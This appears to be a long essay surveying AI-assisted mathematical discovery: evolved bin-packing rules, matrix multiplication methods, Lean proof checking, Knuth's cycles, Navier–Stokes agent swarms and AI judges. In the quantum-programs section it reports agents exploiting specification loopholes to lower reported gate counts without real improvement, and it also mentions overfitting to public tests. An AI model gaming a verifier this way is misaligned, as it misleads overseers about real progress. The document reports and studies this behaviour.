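FunSearch's bin-packing rules clearly beat best fit on the kinds of instances the team evolved them for. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested whether they also work on other instances. It compared three FunSearch rules, two rules by the group behind Evolution of Heuristics, and five hand-designed rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. It left out two datasets that closely resembled the training instances.

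Best fit came first overall, and a FunSearch rule evolved for the OR-Library instances came second. The rule evolved for Weibull instances came last on every dataset, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6% for best fit. Two evolved rules each did best on one dataset, so some are useful specialists. On Weibull instances like those used in training, the Weibull rule still beat best fit by a large margin.

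Sim and colleagues then tried to improve the rules by tuning their constants with a standard program, using up to 5,000 evaluations per rule. The results changed by no more than 2.5% across the whole collection. They conclude that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help.

These results show that the evolved rules are not generally better, but the FunSearch paper claims an advantage only for particular distributions and predicts a future of "automatically-tailored algorithms". Best fit uses no information about the distribution of item sizes, while the evolved rules come from a search on examples drawn from it. A more demanding test would compare the evolved rules with a rule that a person designed for the same distribution.

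Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, designed such a rule. They first worked out what the evolved rules do. The OR-Library rule has 11 conditions, but the last several are redundant. In practice, the rule avoids wasted gaps by putting an item in a bin if that leaves at most 7 units free, and otherwise using only bins that would still have more than 21 units free.

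The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, for no obvious reason. The researchers had to compare its choices, item by item, with those of "worst fit", a rule that picks the emptiest bin. They found that the Weibull rule usually opens a new bin when worst fit would leave a gap of less than about 20, although this number appears nowhere in the code. FunSearch's developers say that its programs tend to be interpretable, but here reading the code didn't reveal how the rule worked.

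Herrmann and Pallez then reduced both rules to one idea with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If an item would leave a gap of at most a, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which at least b units would stay free.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With thresholds chosen for each distribution, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the OR-Library distribution and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull distribution. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. The rule also did better on several other distributions, but that comparison favours it because the researchers adjusted its thresholds for each distribution without evolving new FunSearch rules.

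Herrmann and Pallez also found no earlier work on online bin packing with these two distributions. Researchers had studied item sizes spread evenly from zero upwards, but not with a minimum size like the 20 in the OR-Library instances. FunSearch therefore beat general-purpose rules on a problem that perhaps nobody had thought worth studying, which is weak evidence of novelty. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the case is insufficient evidence of a mathematical discovery, which in their view requires significance and understanding as well as better performance.

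But they found their simple rule by studying the evolved ones. They acknowledge that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them. They also acknowledge that their work resembles the process the FunSearch team envisaged, in which researchers examine a program for interesting features. The model and the search seem to have found a useful behaviour, and people then worked out the principle behind it.

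### The 48-multiplication method

The AlphaEvolve white paper presents its method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices as the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 multiplications that follow from Strassen's method. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum for users of mathematical software, objects that Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that used 48 multiplications, and that Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

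Winograd's method relies on an identity for ordinary numbers:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but two of those three can be reused for many entries of the answer, because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries needs two multiplications of its own, which makes 32. The rows together need eight more and the columns another eight, for a total of 48.

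The identity holds only if a₂b₂ = b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general. Strassen's method works for both, so a program can split a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat each block as a single entry and use the same method to multiply the blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can also be repeated in this way, unlike Winograd's, and it multiplies large n × n matrices in about n^2.792 steps, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's.

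The older methods therefore serve a different purpose, as the post explains. Specialists had drawn this distinction well before AlphaEvolve. For example, cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) gives 49 multiplications as the record for repeatable methods and mentions Winograd's 48 separately. The white paper's wording may mislead readers who don't know the difference, but Winograd's and Waksman's methods don't disprove its claim to be first.

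In November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced, Igor Kaporin published a repeatable 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices that, like AlphaEvolve's, uses complex numbers. He found it with nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) acknowledge it as a "previous similar result" in a footnote to *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first method of this kind over the complex numbers, although Kaporin's was published earlier.

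AlphaEvolve did not copy Kaporin's method, though. Mathematicians regard two such methods as equivalent if certain changes of coordinates turn one into the other. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proved that Kaporin's method has no equivalent that uses only real numbers. AlphaEvolve's has an equivalent that uses only rational numbers, which are real, so the two methods can't be equivalent. AlphaEvolve's method was therefore new, although it was not the first to reduce the count from 49 to 48.

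People also made the method more useful. Davis had pointed out that one multiplication of complex numbers takes three multiplications of real ones, so for real matrices the true count would lie between 50 and 144. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) removed this objection by giving an equivalent method that uses fractions instead of complex numbers. According to Moran and colleagues, finding it took clever use of symmetry and some educated guesses. In March 2026, Dumas and colleagues published a variant with smaller rounding errors, which they believe is the most accurate known method that takes fewer than about n³ steps. AlphaEvolve's result has therefore given mathematicians something to build on, even if its immediate practical value is small. According to MaplePrimes, software usually multiplies matrices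 fastest in the ordinary way, because this makes the best use of memory.

### What changes during a search

You can't tell from a finished program whether its score comes from a new structure or from better constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole search instead. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of about 100 rounds each, with 10,672 programs in total. The runs cover four frameworks, five models and 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests.

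A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and most edits fitted more than one. Its labels exactly matched a person's for about 75% of a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was changing constants. In the mathematical runs, the best program typically grew a third longer, while its number of constants grew by 70%.

Other edits were more likely to raise the score. Replacing a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, and adding or removing an external software library had 3.58 times the odds. The second figure comes from only 104 edits, and the model and the person agreed least on this type of edit. In one example, a program improved greatly after the model added JAX and Optax, two existing libraries for numerical optimisation. Such an edit can change a program's structure completely without adding a new idea to the field.

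Much of the search repeated earlier work. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. Some of this repetition may be useful, since undoing a bad change also restores old lines, but the share of repeated lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The final program was only about four to six edits from the starting program, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were not its ancestors.

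Some of the gains on the programming contests disappeared when the researchers rescored the best programs on the contests' private test cases. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored, meaning their programs had improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

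Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether breakthroughs depend on a lucky answer. They took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run, and gave a model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original program's text. In the median case, they reached 76% of the original score. The researchers conclude that the prompt can broadly reproduce the improvement, though not the exact program.

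This conclusion is too strong, because the 76% is a fraction of the total score, not of the improvement. Suppose a program scores 90 and its successor scores 100. A repeat that scores 76 has reached 76% of the successor's score but is worse than the program the model started from. To measure how much of the improvement each repeat recovered, the researchers would also have to compare it with the earlier program.

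The evidence from the experiment on constants is clearer. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust a few constants in each, keeping the program's structure fixed and allowing only 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of the programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and the tuned version matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem had ended with a score of 0.521, but tuning an earlier program from that run produced a score of 0.886.

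In these runs, ordinary tuning could have achieved most of what the later rounds did. The experiment provides less evidence about the earlier rounds, which produced the structures that the researchers tuned. To find out how much those structures added, the researchers would have to tune the starting programs in the same way. The runs were also short, and their final programs did not necessarily set records.

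Tuning did not help the bin-packing rules in the same way. When Sim and colleagues tuned the best FunSearch rule, its excess on the larger OR-Library instances rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, perhaps because they tuned it on only five instances. FunSearch had tested around a million programs, so it may already have found good constants, whereas a run of 100 rounds leaves many constants unadjusted. The share of a gain that is structural therefore probably depends on both the task and the length of the search.

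## New results found without evolutionary search

FunSearch's developers left theorem proving out of their method because a proof either works or fails, so an attempt that nearly works gets no partial score. Yet AI systems have since become very productive at proofs. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, and people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

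According to Leech and colleagues, most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. An evaluator like the one for cap sets can check a single object, but no finite number of such checks can prove that a statement holds in every case.

### What a proof checker accepts

Lean, the proof checker used for the results below, reads a statement and a proof written in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean therefore practically never accepts an incorrect proof of the formal statement, so the check remains useful however rare correct proofs are.

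Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but it also reports where a rejected proof fails. A model can use the error message to repair that step and try again. The errors don't provide the graded score that FunSearch needs, because the number remaining is a poor measure of how hard they are to fix.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can make a true theorem false or a hard one trivial. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 faults that software could confirm. Some statements had counterexamples. Others were vacuous, meaning nothing satisfies their conditions, so a trivial proof is enough. Such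 faults can raise or lower a system's reported score.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem usually takes much less work than checking the proof. One 199-page paper in OpenAI's October release proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which makes it hard to rig. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

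The formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may offer no confidence in the original text. They describe faithful translation as harder, in general, than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. They found, for example, that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one.

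Experts can still check a particular translation despite a general result of this kind. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even when the written proof has a gap. But a reader who turns to the written proof to learn why the theorem holds may be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the conjecture about the zeta function's zeros. The proof is enormous and exists only as Lean code, with no written argument. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians will need some time to extract its strategy.

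### Knuth's cycles

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved part of a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a grid of m × m × m points. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1 and wrapping around from m − 1 to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes, each of which visits every point exactly once. Knuth (2026), in *Claude’s Cycles*, reports that he had a solution for m = 3 and that a friend, Filip Stappers, had found solutions for m = 4 to 16 by computer, but that neither had a general rule.

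Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. Claude went through 31 "explorations" in about an hour. Simple formulas failed, and trying every possibility was too slow even for m = 3. Simulated annealing found solutions for particular sizes but no pattern that covered them all. In the 30th exploration, Claude returned to a solution that annealing had found ten explorations earlier and noticed that the choice of arrow depended on only one coordinate within each layer of the grid. In the 31st, Claude turned this observation into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

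The rule for the first route is short. Let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m.

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.
- For any other s, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.

Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101. Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m, and Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, formalised Knuth's proof.

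Knuth's analysis also gives an unusually exact measure of how reliable small tests are. For m = 3, there are 11,502 routes that visit every point. Knuth used a fixed recipe to extend each of them to larger odd sizes. Only 1,012 still worked for m = 5, and 996 worked for both 5 and 7, but all 996 work for every odd size. An evaluator that tested only m = 3 would therefore have passed all 11,502 routes, though about 91% of them don't extend to every odd size. One that also tested 5 and 7 would have passed only routes that do, but confirming this requires a proof.

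Nothing in Knuth's account resembles evolutionary selection. Claude worked on one line of attempts and chose which earlier result to revisit, much as the agent in AgentDiscover does. Claude also noticed the pattern, whereas in FunSearch Ellenberg noticed the useful symmetry in a program that the search had found. But Claude ran its programs and saw the results, so it was not a standalone model. Stappers also had to restart it after errors and keep reminding it to take notes.

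Claude made less progress on even sizes and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, got a program for even m ≥ 8 from GPT-5.3 Codex, then asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works. The model returned a 14-page paper that Knuth calls "apparently flawless", and Ho said it needed no editing.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

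The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can speed up without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without an outside force.

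The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

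Parts of this search resemble evolution, since OpenAI began with varied approaches, concentrated on the most promising problem and spread good ideas between groups. But OpenAI does not describe a program that scored partial proofs or a rule for selecting among them. The search was also not independent sampling, because the successful group worked from other agents' intermediate results.

GPT-6 Astra used Lean only after the proof was finished, spending another 17 hours formalizing and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

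The researchers began after hearing encouraging rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They later traced the rumours to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The pair had in fact solved the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

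In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Tao describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted, and both have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof takes an approach that experts had expected, constructing an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 touching spheres became exact in a similar way. Tao does not describe how the models searched, so these two proofs are not evidence for or against evolutionary search.

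### Proofs with a graded score

Some theorems do allow partial progress. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Gemini 4 look for programs for future quantum computers that use fewer resources. Many such programs are too large for any existing computer to test, so the researchers wrote each task as a Lean file with blanks for the program, its resource use, and the proofs that both are correct. The check is pass or fail, but every accepted program has a proven resource use that can serve as a score.

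The cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290-fold |
| Slowing of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Motion in a light-driven molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
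| Energies of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The largest reduction, for the arcsine function, depended least on formal proof. The agents first used only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could test a program in seconds. This alone reduced the resources the program needed about 260-fold. With Lean, they could then use other operations, which reduced them by a further 11%. The agents had no similarly fast test for the three scientific simulations.

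Shirobokov and colleagues did not prescribe a search method. Several teams of agents worked on each problem, kept their best verified programs and notes on dead ends in a shared wiki, and criticised one another's proposals at scheduled conferences. New teams could start from the best verified program, as in greedy search. In the molecule task, the leading team changed eight times. Averaged over the three simulations, 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. This breakdown does not establish whether one team with the whole budget would have done worse.

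Agents with access to the files could have cheated by weakening a theorem or adding an axiom. To prevent this, a separate verifier compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. Some agents still found loopholes in the specifications. In one case, they lowered the reported number of Toffoli gates, a common three-qubit operation, by exploiting how the specification counted them, without improving the circuit. Researchers and agent teams closed these loopholes by revising the specifications. AlphaEvolve's researchers had to repair their numerical evaluators for the same reason.

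### Models as judges

Most research questions have neither a scoring program nor a formal statement. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses a tournament instead. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents propose hypotheses. A model compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the results determine each one's Elo rating, a measure best known from chess. Other agents then refine and combine the highest-rated hypotheses. This is evolutionary search without an exact check, roughly the reverse of how the mathematical results above were found.

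The difference between two hypotheses' Elo ratings predicts how often the judge will prefer one to the other. For a hypothesis with a 200-point lead, the predicted rate is about 76%. Repeated comparisons make the ratings more precise, but they can't correct a consistent bias in the judge. If a judge prefers a fluent false hypothesis to a clumsy true one in 60% of comparisons, the false one will win a majority of 101 independent comparisons about 98% of the time.

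A tournament is therefore only as good as the judge's preferences, and several results suggest that judges and proposers can make the same mistakes:

- **Misreading the question.** Aletheia's AI verifier passed 50 answers that were correct only for an unintended reading of an Erdős problem. Where the problem statement was itself flawed, a different model might have misread it too.
- **Repeating a false belief.** When Kalai and colleagues had models compare two of their own answers, most of the errors that survived were ones the model had made twice.
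- **Copying a faulty assumption.** Claude Fable 5 left planned experiments out of its launch program, then checked for completeness against the launch program's own list.

A judge can also share a proposer's bias toward long, fluent text. Using a different model as the judge may help with shared factual errors and biases, but not when both models work from the same faulty problem statement or data.

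Criticism by a similar model is still useful. In the quantum project, discussion at the conferences helped filter out inaccurate cost estimates, even though all the large runs used the same Gemini model. One team's proof that a shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams, though the proof meant that the other agents did not have to rely on anyone's opinion.

### Matching claims to evidence

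A system can also claim only what its checks support. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) designed their research agent, *EPOCH*, around this rule. Each task starts with a contract that lists the permitted changes, the required checks, the budget and the claims a result may support. For every candidate, the model must state a hypothesis, predict its effect and name a test that could refute it. Each check ends in "supported", "refuted" or "unresolved", and EPOCH keeps a candidate only if every applicable check supports it. After the search, an independent program repeats the checks on the frozen result.

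Under these rules, the tests of Claude's cycles up to m = 101 would have supported a claim about those sizes, but a claim about all odd sizes would have stayed unresolved until Knuth's proof. IBM's team similarly separated proven distances from upper limits by hand in its catalogue of quantum codes.

EPOCH averaged 0.65 on 12 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark for writing faster algorithms, compared with 0.53 for AdaEvolve, the best competitor. On held-out test inputs for seven tasks, its lead over AdaEvolve fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Overfitting may not explain all of that drop, because the two sets of tasks differ. On 14 mathematical tasks, EPOCH scored 0.57 and OpenEvolve scored 0.56.

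Guo and colleagues also tested EPOCH with parts removed on six tasks that involve tuning machine-learning models. Without the attempts to refute candidates, the average score fell from 77 to 36. But the scores are rescaled so that the best version on each task gets 100 and the worst gets 0, which can make a tiny difference look large. The experiment suggests that trying to refute candidates improves a search, but it doesn't show by how much.

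EPOCH doesn't provide a way to check claims where none exists. Guo and colleagues say they don't aim to replace validation by specialists, and they tested the system on code, mathematics and tuning, where programs can do much of the checking. In other fields, its main benefit might be that more claims stay marked "unresolved".

### Slow tests in the laboratory

In biology, the outside check is often an experiment. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedical research, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but according to Zitnik, evidence that such systems can go from a hypothesis to an experiment to a better hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

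The quality of the proposals matters much more when tests are expensive. Suppose one hypothesis in 1,000 is true and a laboratory has the budget for only 50 tests. If it picks hypotheses at random, the chance that at least one is true is about 5%. If a model's ranking raises the share of true hypotheses among those it tests to 5%, that chance rises to 92%. A model can therefore be very useful for choosing what to test even if it is far too unreliable to decide which hypotheses are true.

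A positive result may also be wrong. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true effects and gives a false positive for 5% of false hypotheses. If 5% of the hypotheses are true, only 46% of the positive results are correct. Repeating each positive experiment independently takes more time and money, but about 93% of the results that are positive both times are correct. An evolutionary search that built on every first positive result would start from a false hypothesis more than half the time.

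Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep reviewing hypotheses as results arrive and maintain a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. Scientists would still choose which experiments to pursue.

### Whether premise 1 still holds

Premise 1 says that standalone models seldom have ideas that are both new and correct, and that they cannot reliably sort those ideas from the rest. These results certainly weaken the first claim, and could be read as refuting the whole premise. OpenAI's October release contains full solutions to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed. According to Leech and colleagues, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. GPT-5.4 Pro proved Knuth's even case in response to a single request, though it had the program and Knuth's note to work from.

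The part about sorting is harder to assess, because people tend to publish results that have passed a check. The assessment depends on whether the check came during the search or after it.

| Result | Checks during the search | Checks afterwards | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles for odd m | Test programs | More tests, Knuth's proof, Lean | None described |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Code and other agents | Lean | None described |
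| Navier–Stokes and Euler without a force | Not described | Lean | Not described |
| Quantum programs | Lean and numerical tests | Separate Lean verifier | Best verified program kept as a possible start |

The forced Navier–Stokes proof seems to be the best evidence against premise 1, since the agents settled on it before the formal check. But if Bastounis and colleagues are right that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, the check can't show that the agents' original argument was sound. GPT-6 Astra may have repaired gaps while formalising it. The theorem would still stand, but it would be weaker evidence that the agents could recognise a correct proof on their own.

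The other reading is that an outside check is still necessary and evolution is optional. The quantum project supports the need for a check, because its verifier had to reject broken proofs and inaccurate estimates from one of the strongest models available. OpenAI's withdrawal of three proofs from its October release supports it too. Knuth's cycles and the forced Navier–Stokes proof show that models can find important new results without scored selection. Both searches still depended on feedback, as does premise 4, but they had no fixed rule for scoring candidates and choosing which to develop.

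These results also can't show that such a rule would have been useless. Most of them are proofs, which FunSearch's method was never suited to finding, and nobody reran the searches with evolution for comparison. Evolution can still contribute where a graded score exists, as it did in August 2026, when AlphaEvolve helped lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent.
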